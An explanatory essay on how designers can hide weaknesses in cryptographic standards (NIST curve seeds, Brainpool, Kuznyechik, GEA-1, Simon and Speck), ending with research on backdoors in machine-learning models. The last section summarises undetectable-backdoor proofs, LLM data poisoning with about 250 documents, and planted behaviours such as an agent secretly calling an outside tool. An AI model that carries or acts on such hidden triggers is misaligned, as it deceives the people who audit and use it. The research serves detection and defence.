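In November 2013 NIST began a review of how it develops cryptographic standards. In July 2014 a panel of outside experts urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published a final description of its process, which lists principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit, and commits NIST to seeking public comment on drafts.

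The added expertise was probably the more important change. NIST had already asked for comments on the draft that contained Dual_EC_DRBG, and Gjøsteen had sent objections, though after the deadline. But NIST lacked the expertise to evaluate the generator on its own. In an internal draft of the ANSI version, Kelsey had written "here's the limit of my competence" beside the part on such generators and asked Johnson or "one of the NSA guys" to look it over. The reforms did not end NIST's relationship with NSA, because US law still requires NIST to consult it.

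### Seeds from an unknown source

The disclosures also renewed suspicion of the standard elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which secure much of the web. NSA had supplied a 160-bit number, called a seed, for each curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that NSA did not explain where the seeds came from.

The seed was supposed to show that nobody had chosen the curve. In NIST's procedure, the designer feeds the seed into the hash function SHA-1 and turns the result into a number c. The curve is then

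y² = x³ − 3x + b, where b²c = −27,

again modulo a large prime. If the equation for b has no solution, or the curve fails the public security tests, the designer tries another seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the published seed leads to the published curve.

This prevents a designer from starting with a weak curve and finding a seed to match, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. But a designer can still try seeds until one produces a weak curve, as the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out in 1999. If one curve in a million had a flaw that only NSA knew about, he wrote, NSA could generate a million seeds to find one that produced a flawed curve.

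Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, carried out such a search. They had no secret flaw to plant, so they used a harmless marker instead: the number b had to begin with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, a notation that writes each group of four bits as one of the digits 0 to 9 or A to F. One number in 2^32 begins this way. They also required the curve to pass a strict set of security tests, which only about one in 2^15 does. The search should therefore take about

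2^32 × 2^15 = 2^47 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 seeds.

They used a newer hash function and a simpler formula for b than NIST's. With 41 graphics cards, each hashing 170 million seeds a second, they found a 256-bit curve within seven hours, enough time to hash about 1.8 × 10^14 seeds. Like NIST's curves, it comes with a seed that anyone can hash and check.

### Where the NIST seeds came from

For years the best account of the NIST seeds was that Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at NSA, had generated them by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and had then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. That year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a reward to anyone who could explain the seeds.

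Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026, after using the company's AI model Claude to find the answer. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the method. NSA's programmers started drand48, an ordinary random number generator on Unix computers, from the computer's clock. They took 20 bytes of its output at a time as a seed until one gave a valid curve. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd they tried. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result.

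About half of the seeds that appear valid were never used, for reasons that remain unexplained. For P-256, the programmers passed over the 876th seed, which would also have worked. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have rejected good curves half the time. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, adds that most of the curves' starting points are also unexplained.

Could NSA have picked the clock time on purpose? There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda allows for any of them, and for any of the first 16 valid curves from each, to cover the skipped seeds. That gives

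63,000,000 × 16 ≈ 10^9 ≈ 2^30 choices.

He concludes that this is too few to hit a small class of weak curves, and he is right if the class is small enough. If one curve in 2^60 were weak, a designer with 2^30 choices would have about one chance in a billion of finding a weak one. But Scott had imagined a flaw in one curve in a million, and the same designer would then have about a thousand weak curves to choose from.

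A different argument covers the common flaws. Valsorda cites two mathematicians, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who think it implausible that a weakness NSA could have targeted this way would have escaped public researchers for so long. By 2026 those researchers had been looking for more than 25 years. Checking a single curve was demanding work in 1997, so NSA would have struggled to test a billion. It is unlikely that a flaw common enough for NSA to find under that limit would have been missed by everyone else.

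NSA could have avoided the dispute by publishing two numbers for each curve, the clock reading and the count. For P-256 these are 871696354 and 1842. Nobody seems to have withheld them deliberately. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that years later nobody could remember how the engineers had made the seeds, and some people grew sceptical without an answer.

### Rigging a natural-looking recipe

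Scott had proposed a simpler method in 1999, which was to start with the digits of pi and count upwards until the curve passes the tests. In 2005 Brainpool, a German consortium, similarly took its seeds from the digits of e, the base of natural logarithms, and published the procedure so that others could check it.

When Bernstein and colleagues ran that procedure, it did not reproduce any of Brainpool's published curves below 512 bits. The consortium had used a slightly different rule for handling failed candidates, which appeared in a later document from 2010. The researchers could find no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's documents or on its website. They took no position on whether anyone had sabotaged a curve, but even without sabotage, a published procedure offers little protection unless someone runs it.

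They then asked how much freedom a dishonest designer would still have if everybody did run it. They wrote a recipe for a curve they called BADA55-VPR-224. The recipe starts from the cosine of 1, because MD5 had already used sines and Brainpool had used e. It uses the strongest version of the latest standard hash function and a 32-bit counter. It flips every bit of the seed for the curve's first coefficient to get the seed for the second, which avoids the embarrassing overlap in Brainpool's numbers. Each choice has a respectable reason, and the recipe is simpler than Brainpool's.

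The first coefficient of the resulting curve contains the digits BADA55. The chance of this happening in any one recipe is about 1 in 136,000. The researchers had decided on the string in advance and then tried about 2^20 recipes, just over a million. They combined these options:

| Choice in the recipe | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Familiar constant, such as π, e, √2 or cos(1) | 17 |
| The constant or its reciprocal | almost 2 |
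| Where to start reading its binary digits | slightly more than 2 |
| Whether to round the last digit or cut it off | about 1.5 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the input to the hash function | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
| How to get both coefficients from one seed | 8 |

No row offers more than 17 options, but together the rows allow roughly 900,000 to a million recipes. Bernstein and colleagues found that people who saw one recipe noticed only a few of these choices and could not believe there were a million alternatives. Varying the prime and the form of the curve as well would have given more than 2^30 recipes.

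A sceptic could accuse the researchers of using the same trick by making a few curves, looking for an amusing string in the results, and pretending they had wanted it all along. To answer this, they published a second curve, made from e by another plausible recipe, that contains the same string.

### Counting the recipes

The chance of success follows from the same calculation as for a designer who searches for a weak S-box. Suppose a hidden flaw affects a fraction p of the possible outputs, and a designer has N recipes that they could defend in public. If the outputs are independent, all N are sound with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one has the flaw is

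1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives this formula and notes that the result is close to Np when Np is small. If N = 2^20 and p = 2^−20, the designer would get one flawed output on average, and the chance of getting at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. For the marker in BADA55-VPR-224, Np is nearly 8 and the chance is over 99.9 per cent.

The important number is therefore how many recipes the designer could have used, which can't be determined from the published recipe. Bernstein and colleagues also estimated this number for two stricter policies. One takes the smallest coefficient that passes the tests, with no hash function or constant. A designer can still choose the security level, the size and form of the prime, the form of the curve and several other details, which gives 294,912 combinations. The other accepts only the fastest curve that meets the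 security requirements. Here they counted at most about 80 competitive primes and 12 sets of requirements, so fewer than 960 curves.

For a secret flaw in one curve out of a million, the policies compare as follows:

| Rule for accepting a curve | Choices open to the designer | Chance of planting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of any seed | billions | nearly certain |
| Hash of a familiar constant | about 2^20 | 65% |
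| Smallest coefficient | 294,912 | 26% |
| Fastest curve | under 960 | under 0.1% |

The percentages are rough upper estimates for these counts, since different combinations may give the same curve. They also apply only if the secret flaw exists. To gauge how common such a flaw might be, Bernstein and colleagues looked at publicly known attacks. Among curves not designed to resist them, these attacks worked on fractions ranging from one in 16 to about one in 33 million, and some worked on far smaller fractions. A designer who knew of a new attack that worked on close to one in 16 curves could produce a vulnerable curve under any of the four rules.

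The formula also shows when a hashed seed is good evidence. To exploit Dual_EC_DRBG, a designer needs to know how P and Q are related. If Q comes from a hash, the designer can't choose d first, and can only hope that the hash lands on a point whose multiplier they already know. Suppose they have calculated 2^60 such points and can try 2^60 seeds. There are about 2^256 points on the curve, so Np is

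2^60 × 2^60 ÷ 2^256 = 2^−136,

which is practically zero. An unexplained seed would have been enough to clear Q, although it was not enough to clear the curves.

### Leaving the designer less to choose

One remedy is to reduce N. SafeCurves, a website by Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, calls a curve "somewhat rigid" if the unexplained parts of its recipe give the designer only a few bits of control, and "manipulatable" if the recipe has a large unexplained input. According to the site, the best protection is to explain every criterion and take the smallest number that meets them all. The designer can then influence only the criteria, and Bernstein and Lange expect public research to converge on those.

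That expectation is reasonable for speed, which anyone can measure, but less reasonable for security, because experts disagree about which precautions matter. Bernstein is also not neutral, since he designed Curve25519, the best-known example of a curve chosen for speed. But he and his colleagues admitted that they knew of no proposal that would leave the designer only one possible curve.

Another remedy is public randomness, random values that a source outside anyone's control produces after all the other choices are final. A committee could proceed like this:

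1. Publish the complete program that will generate the component, including every security test.
2. Name a future public event, such as a set of national lottery draws, and say exactly how the results will enter the program.
3. Wait for the event, run the program once and publish the output.

The committee must settle on one recipe before knowing the random values, so it gets a single draw, and its chance of a flawed output falls to p however many recipes it considered. The method also avoids the main objection to David Kahn's idea of drawing the DES S-boxes from a hat, because the program can reject weak candidates, as long as the designers are willing to publish their tests. IBM could not have published its tests in 1975 without revealing differential cryptanalysis.

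The draw must happen only once. If the committee can use a bug in the program or a disputed lottery result as an excuse to repeat it, each repetition adds one to N. Ten draws would raise the chance of a one-in-a-million flaw to one in 100,000. Someone who can influence the event, or see the result early and cancel it, has the same advantage as whoever published last in the 1976 proposal to combine three sets of S-boxes. Using draws from several countries makes this harder.

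Some choices also can't be made at random. In an online discussion of *Million Dollar Curve*, a proposal to generate a curve from lottery results, one participant objected that the prime cannot be random, because fast arithmetic requires primes of a special form. The coefficient can be random, but he thought taking the smallest one would work just as well. If a hidden flaw affected every curve over a particular prime, drawing the coefficient by lottery would not help.

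Designers can also let users make their own parameters. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator, so that no single secret would break every copy. They also suggested discarding about half of each output instead of 16 bits. For a 256-bit curve, even someone who knew e would have to guess 128 missing bits, which is infeasible. This second change would have disabled the backdoor even if nobody knew where Q came from.

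## 2015 to 2021: checking a designer's explanation against the design

Outsiders can rerun a published procedure, but designers often give only a sentence or two about where a component came from. If that explanation is specific enough, analysts can still test it. They work out what properties a component with the claimed origin should have, measure the real one, and calculate how often the claimed process would produce such a result. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers did this for a Russian S-box and a mobile phone cipher. Over the same period, experts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) struggled to get a testable explanation for two NSA ciphers.

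### A table said to be random

Russia adopted a hash function called Streebog in 2012 and a cipher called Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a table that replaces one byte with another and contains each of the 256 possible values exactly once. The standards include the table but no explanation of it.

The designers gave their explanation in parts. In a 2013 talk, Vasily Shishkin said that S-boxes from a random search score below the best known ones but "do not have a pronounced analytical structure" that an attacker might exploit (translated in Perrin, 2019, *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*). Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) were more specific in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, writing that the S-box dated from 2007 and came from a pseudorandom search, in which a computer generates random-looking candidates and tests them. They wrote that they selected for good results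 on five measures, including resistance to differential and linear cryptanalysis, and that "no secret structure was enforced".

The table is better than any a computer could be expected to find by trying random tables, and it has a short formula. Neither should be true if this explanation is right.

In their 2015 conference slides, *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and Stribob*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko estimated that a random table has at most a 2^−82.7 chance of having such good differential properties. A search testing a billion tables a second would take about 250 million years to find one.

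A year later, the same researchers published a formula for the table in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1* (2016). The formula splits the byte into halves that act on each other, roughly as DES does with its blocks, but uses multiplication where DES uses exclusive-or. Circuits based on it were 2.5 times smaller and eight times faster than earlier ones. Perrin and Udovenko then found a very different formula, based on logarithms, in *Exponential S-Boxes* (2016). Neither formula looked to them like a natural way to design an S-box, and they suspected that both resulted from something simpler.

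### The formula

Perrin published the simpler formula in 2019 and named it TKlog, after the Russian committee responsible for the algorithms. It uses a version of the byte arithmetic in AES in which every non-zero byte is a power of the byte 2. For most inputs it works like this:

1. Find the exponent k for which the input equals 2^k.
2. Divide k by 17, giving a quotient j and a remainder i.
3. Write 16 − i in binary. Start with 252 and exclusive-or it with 18, 38, 36 or 48 for each 1 in the last, second-last, third-last or fourth-last place.
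4. Look up entry j in a fixed list of the numbers 0 to 14, raise 2^17 to that power, and exclusive-or the result with the value from step 3.

For the input 2, k is 1, so i is 1 and j is 0. In binary, 16 − 1 is 1111, so step 3 uses all four constants and gives 220. Entry 0 in the list is 0, and any non-zero byte to the power 0 is 1, so step 4 gives 220 ⊕ 1 = 221, the value in the published table. For the input 4, i is 2 and j is still 0. Step 3 gives 206 and step 4 adds the same 1, for an output of 207, which also matches the table.

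Slightly different rules cover the sixteen inputs that are zero or have no remainder. The other 240 fall into sixteen groups of fifteen, one for each nonzero remainder, and step 4 treats every group the same way. Anyone can run Perrin's short program and compare all 256 outputs with the standard, so nobody disputes that the formula works, but there is disagreement about whether it could be a coincidence.

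### Estimating the chance of a coincidence

Perrin counted how many tables the TKlog formula can produce. There are 16 suitable versions of the arithmetic, about 2^30.3 sets of four constants, 256 starting values and 15! orders for the list:

16 × 2^30.3 × 2^8 × 15! ≈ 2^82.6.

There are 256! ≈ 2^1684 ways to fill in the whole table, so a random table has a TKlog formula with probability

2^82.6 ÷ 2^1684 ≈ 2^−1601.

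On his question-and-answer page *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020), Perrin compares this with winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

Shishkin and Marshalko had already objected that any table has many representations, and an analyst who looks for long enough will find some pattern. This is a serious objection in general, and it defeated some of the claims about links between the DES S-boxes. It is much too weak here. Suppose the designers tried 2^80 random tables, and analysts would have been equally impressed by any of 2^60 different families of formulas, each as small as TKlog. The chance that any table they tried belongs to any of the families is at most

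2^80 × 2^60 × 2^−1601 = 2^−1461.

Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (2019). They found that truly random tables of this kind have nearly the same cryptographic properties and are all equally unstructured.

But all these figures hold only if every table was equally likely. If the designers chose random constants for the TKlog formula, their search was random in a sense, but every table it produced would have had the structure. Perrin tested a million random TKlog tables. About one in 1,500 did at least as well as the Russian table on both his differential and linear measures, so a modest search within the family could have found one that good.

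He argues that the designers' description would still be misleading. He compares them to someone who promises five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, produces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and then says they rolled dice. The explanation also conflicts with the memo's statement that nobody had enforced a secret structure.

### The designers' reply

When Perrin's paper appeared, Streebog was already in an ISO standard, and ISO was close to adding Kuznyechik to another. Yoshida and Hammell (2019) record in *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* that national delegations questioned the designers in April 2019. Austria, Denmark, Britain and others wanted an explanation before going further. Most were careful not to allege a backdoor.

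Shishkin replied that the designers had not known about the structure and would have changed the S-box if they had. He pointed out that Perrin had found no attack, and said it would be "dumb" to weaken ciphers that protect Russia's own classified information. Tanja Lange answered that the US had also recommended Dual_EC_DRBG for government use.

The most useful exchange was about how the program searched. Lange and Stefan Kölbl, from the Danish delegation, asked whether it had improved one table step by step or started afresh each time. Stepwise improvement can produce much better results than chance, so it might have explained the table's resistance to differential attacks. Shishkin said that the candidates were independent, that the program filled each table one byte at a time, and that the team stopped when they were "exhausted". His answers ruled out the more plausible kinds of search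 and left the kind least consistent with Perrin's figures.

Experts also asked for the exact thresholds and the code so they could repeat the search. Shishkin said that publishing a search's starting values was not common practice at the time. Later that year, the S-box's reported designer told Perrin that he had lost the program.

ISO postponed Kuznyechik for a six-month study. Among other things, it asked experts to report any attacks, estimate the probability of the TKlog structure, and specify the generation method they assumed. Such a probability means little unless people agree on that method. Tomer Ashur, of the Belgian delegation, had expressed reservations about Perrin's estimate. When ISO amended the standard in 2021, it added only SM4, a Chinese cipher from the same draft.

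The false explanation is not evidence of an attack. Perrin still knew of no attack in February 2020, and nobody seems to have published one since. He was most concerned about Streebog, whose designers had also printed its mixing step as a 64-by-64 grid of bits without mentioning that it can be described compactly in the same arithmetic. One known way to build a backdoored cipher needs an S-box that maps one family of evenly shifted sets to another. The Russian S-box has such sets among its outputs but not its inputs. Perrin thinks users should avoid both algorithms until the designers explain the whole process, whether or not anyone meant harm.

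### A 64-bit key with 40-bit strength

GEA-1 is a cipher designed in 1998 for the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) for use in GPRS, an early system for mobile internet access. ETSI kept the design secret but stated that the key had 64 bits. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), Beierle, Derbez and colleagues report that they obtained the algorithm from an anonymous source and confirmed that it matched the one in commercial phones.

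GEA-1 mixes the key with some public values to make a 64-bit string, which it uses to fill three registers. These registers, A, B and C, hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. They then produce a stream of bits that the phone combines with the message. Beierle and colleagues found that A and C together have only 2^40 possible starting states, although they hold 64 bits and so should have close to 2^64.

A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose a four-bit string s₁s₂s₃s₄ fills two registers of two bits each. The first receives s₁ ⊕ s₂ and s₃, and the second receives s₁ ⊕ s₂ and s₄. Neither register looks weak, since each can hold all four values, but their first bits always agree, which leaves eight joint states instead of sixteen. Flipping both s₁ and s₂ changes neither register. In GEA-1, 24 independent changes of this kind have no effect on A or C.

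To exploit this, an attacker tries all 2^40 joint states of A and C. For each, they work out what register B must have produced and look it up in a precomputed table. They need 65 known bits of the stream, which they can get by guessing predictable parts of internet packet headers. On a computer cluster, Beierle and colleagues built the table in 30 minutes and then recovered the starting state in 25 minutes on average. An attacker can calculate the key from that state and decrypt the whole session.

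To see whether the weakness could be an accident, the researchers kept GEA-1's register lengths and filling procedure, but chose the internal wiring of the registers at random from the standard kind. For a million random versions of A and C, they counted how many bits of the joint state were lost:

| Bits lost | Random designs |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 998,027 |
| 5 | 1,490 |
| 6 | 366 |
| 7 | 86 |
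| 8 | 26 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

GEA-1 loses 24 bits. A million trials are too few to measure directly how often that happens, but the counts fall about fourfold with each extra bit lost. If that trend continues, a 24-bit loss would occur about once in 2^47 designs, too rare for anyone to have found by random trial in 1998. In 2022, Beierle, Beyne and colleagues made a similar estimate and worked out a method that could have produced GEA-1's registers deliberately.

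The documents already suggested a motive. Under ETSI's requirements, the algorithm should be "generally exportable" and as strong as that allowed. French rules from 1998 relaxed controls on the use and import of ciphers that an attacker could break in 2^40 trials. After the paper came out, a spokesperson told VICE that ETSI had followed export regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1" (*Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, 2021).

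ETSI's admission makes this the clearest of the three cases. DES's 56-bit key length was public, but GEA-1's users had no way to know that their 64-bit key gave them only 40 bits of protection. In 2013, ETSI told phone makers to stop including GEA-1, yet all six models that Beierle and colleagues tested, released between 2016 and 2018, still supported it. An attacker with a fake base station could make such a phone reuse an old key with GEA-1, and so decrypt an earlier session that had used a stronger cipher.

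The question of whether this kind of weakness is a backdoor came up again in 2023, over TEA1, a cipher for TETRA, a radio system used by critical services. ETSI (2023) said that export controls determine the strength of TETRA's encryption. According to Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*, ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" because the controls meant that nobody had weakened the cipher covertly. Wouter Bokslag, one of the researchers who had studied TEA1, replied that deliberately weakening a cipher without telling the public is a backdoor. His argument is stronger for GEA-1, because users can't tell from a public rule that some ciphers must be weak which ones are, or by how much.

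### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two families of ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, in 2013. It explained how they worked and why they were fast, but gave no security rationale. The US proposed them to ISO in 2014, and NSA employees who had helped design them became the project's editors. When delegates asked for a security rationale, one editor said in 2015 that providing it was not the designers' job.

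NSA finally released design notes for Simon and Speck in 2017. In discussing security, NSA mostly cited outside research, sometimes inaccurately. For example, it wrote that counters in both ciphers block an attack based on rotating bits, and cited a paper by Tomer Ashur and Yunwen Liu. But Ashur and Liu showed how to extend such attacks to ciphers with counters, using Speck as an example.

One claim was specific enough to test. NSA wrote that every version had a security margin of more than 25 per cent, meaning that the best attacks left at least a quarter of the rounds unbroken. ISO experts checked this using other numbers in the notes. For Simon with 128-bit blocks, a single attack pattern stops being useful after 37 rounds. NSA estimated "very conservatively" that combining many patterns might extend this by half, and an attacker can usually add a round at each end:

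37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds.

The version with a 128-bit key has 68 rounds, which leaves a margin of 15 per cent. NSA then reduced the allowance for combined patterns from 50 per cent to 25 per cent, saying that readers had mistaken an upper bound for an exact value. The same calculation now gives 48.25 rounds and a margin of 29 per cent, so the claim holds. But this result depended almost entirely on the new allowance, which outsiders could not derive. NSA supported it only with a reference to outside research and its own unpublished analysis.

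At ISO, a draft needs broad agreement, and a two-thirds majority can count as that when there is doubt. Three ballots hovered around the line:

| Results discussed at | For | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Berlin, October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Wuhan, April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In Berlin, opponents asked whether NSA had known in 2013 of the attacks that academics published later, and whether it knew of others. The editors declined to answer, as Coppersmith had when Biham and Shamir asked him a similar question about DES. In an information sheet for the ISO committee, NSA stated that it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. Outsiders can't check this statement, though it may well be true.

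The Wuhan meeting voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with four abstentions. The committee said the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security, and nobody had published an attack on the full number of rounds. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* notes that ISO published separate standards in November 2018 for using both ciphers in radio tags. The cancellation shows that delegates wanted reasons for the design that they could check, and some of their distrust came from NSA's history with Dual_EC_DRBG.

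### When the test fails

Analysis of an S-box can refute its designer's account of where it came from only if the designer has given one. Perrin describes an earlier study of Skipjack, another NSA cipher with an unexplained S-box. Only about one random table in 2^55 resists linear cryptanalysis as well as Skipjack's does, so somebody must have designed it to. But this didn't contradict NSA, which had never said the table was random. A vague claim, such as "chosen at random from a suitable set", is almost as hard to refute, because it fits any table until the designer names the set.

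The test also works much better on weaknesses that someone built than on ones they selected. GEA-1's flaw was too rare to find by trial and error, so it stood out once researchers measured the right property. A designer who generates a million random S-boxes and picks the weakest leaves much less evidence, because the chosen S-box is unusual only by a measure that the designer alone knows. Statistical tests would support the claim that it was random, and in a sense it was, because the designer generated it randomly before selecting it.

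Finally, analysts need to know what the claimed process normally produces. For an S-box they can count the possibilities, and for GEA-1 they could generate a million alternatives on a computer. An AI developer's claim that a model came from ordinary training is harder to test this way. Each alternative would require another training run, and even honest developers' runs differ in their data, settings and random seeds. Outsiders would have few models to compare, and no agreed measure of how much ordinary models can differ.

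## 2022 to 2026: behaviour planted in trained models, and what auditors found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some trained models can contain a backdoor that neither the buyer nor anyone else can detect, even with access to every weight. The models in the proof are far simpler than a language model. But the proof depends on the source of the random numbers for training, which a developer's documentation could easily leave out.

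### A backdoor that no test can find

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The classifier does well on the bank's own test cases. But the company keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so it could sell approvals.

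Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test is more than negligibly better than guessing at telling the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition has a weaker, black-box version, in which the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and a stronger, white-box version, in which the tester also has the model's complete description.

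The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The dishonest trainer builds a signature checker into the model, and a valid signature in the input overrides the normal answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the override. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

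A tester who also had the weights might find the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. The tester would then be in much the same position as the critics of Dual_EC_DRBG, who knew that a master key existed but could not produce it. Finding the checker would still be damning, because a legitimate loan classifier does not need one.

The white-box result covers a narrower class of models. Each of these turns an input x into m features and answers yes or no according to the sign of

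w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Each g is a list of random numbers, and g·x multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of the input x and adds up the results. Each b is a random shift. Training adjusts only the weights w and leaves every g and b as the trainer drew them.

A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can add the same small change to any input and shift the value t in every feature cos(2πt) by about a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every feature changes sign, and so does the answer. For example, a feature of 0.81 at t = 0.1 becomes −0.81 at t = 0.6. Telling the rigged numbers from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some newer encryption standards rely on the same kind of problem being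 hard.

### Who supplies the random numbers

The trainer otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so a client could check the data, the code and every step of the arithmetic and still accept a backdoored model. Publishing the random numbers afterwards doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from numbers drawn honestly.

To keep the trainer from choosing the numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, that the trainer could prove it had drawn them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The joint method resembles the 1976 proposal to combine three sets of S-boxes for DES, but it suits this problem much better because these features only have to be random.

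Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers and to testers with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be random, compress n input numbers into m, and stay fixed during training. The backdoor is a secret change that anyone who knows it can add to any input to produce a very different input with almost the same output. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test for the backdoor can beat guessing by more than about √(m/n). For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this limit is 0.1, and it falls as the compression increases.

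Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing one. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, inspecting the finished network can't reveal whether its trainer has this knowledge, but showing where the random numbers came from would make it very unlikely.

### What the proofs do not cover

The 2022 white-box proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this distribution gives a tester a natural standard to compare the weights against. Language models have no such standard, because training changes their weights and nobody knows what distribution the weights of an honestly trained model should follow. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to language models, but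 testing them is no easier.

Further training might also destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make the signature version survive any number of further training steps, but left the question open for the white-box version. A language model's random weights are only the starting point for training on trillions of tokens. The 2022 backdoor may also be of limited use to an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in its lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can do better than one who uses it.

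A later result by Kalavasis and colleagues extends white-box undetectability to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical, and even the models without backdoors in the proof would have to contain scrambled programs. No proof so far shows that a backdoor in the kind of language model people use could escape detection by someone who has the weights. The black-box theorem applies more widely, since it covers any model used as a classifier. An auditor who can only ask the model questions can't rule out a backdoor that the developer built in directly.

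### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 657, and uses the program to calculate 20 + 657, which is 677, and 30 − 657, which is 373 modulo 1,000. The user then has the program add these two results, which gives 1,050, or 50 modulo 1,000. Because the random number scrambles the inputs to all three calculations, the program gets all of them right about 0.85³, or 61 per cent, of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the majority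 answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1 per cent.

Suppose the true answers nearly follow a linear function of n input numbers. The user picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest, runs the model on those two points, and extends the line through the results to get the answer. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. Because the user never gives the model the original input, a trigger in it has no effect.

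The method can make answers less accurate, because its guaranteed error can be up to 20n times the model's own, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 input numbers, a model accurate to 0.001 yields answers guaranteed accurate only to 2. Goldwasser and colleagues improved this bound for well-behaved noise and proved similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Their method relies on an assumption about the true answers but assumes nothing about the model beyond its average accuracy, which the user can test. This is a strength because a dishonest seller cannot control the true answers. But a good reply to a prompt is not a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of its words, and they left broader classes of functions to future work.

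### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker needs control of the training process to tamper with random numbers or weights, but can poison a model just by getting text into its training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty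 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

This makes poisoned documents hard to find by spot checks. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset would contain roughly 155 million documents. A reader would have to draw about 1.9 million of them at random for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document, and would then have to recognise it.

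Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

The figure of 250 is not a universal minimum, as later fine-tuning experiments show:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Training examples needed |
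|---|---|---|
| *SilentCall* (2026) | An agent secretly calls an outside tool | Common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, never below 750 |
| Lamerton and Roger | A fixed reply to a fixed phrase | Under 900 |
| Lamerton and Roger | A narrow loyalty to one politician | About 60,000, including examples of when to refuse |

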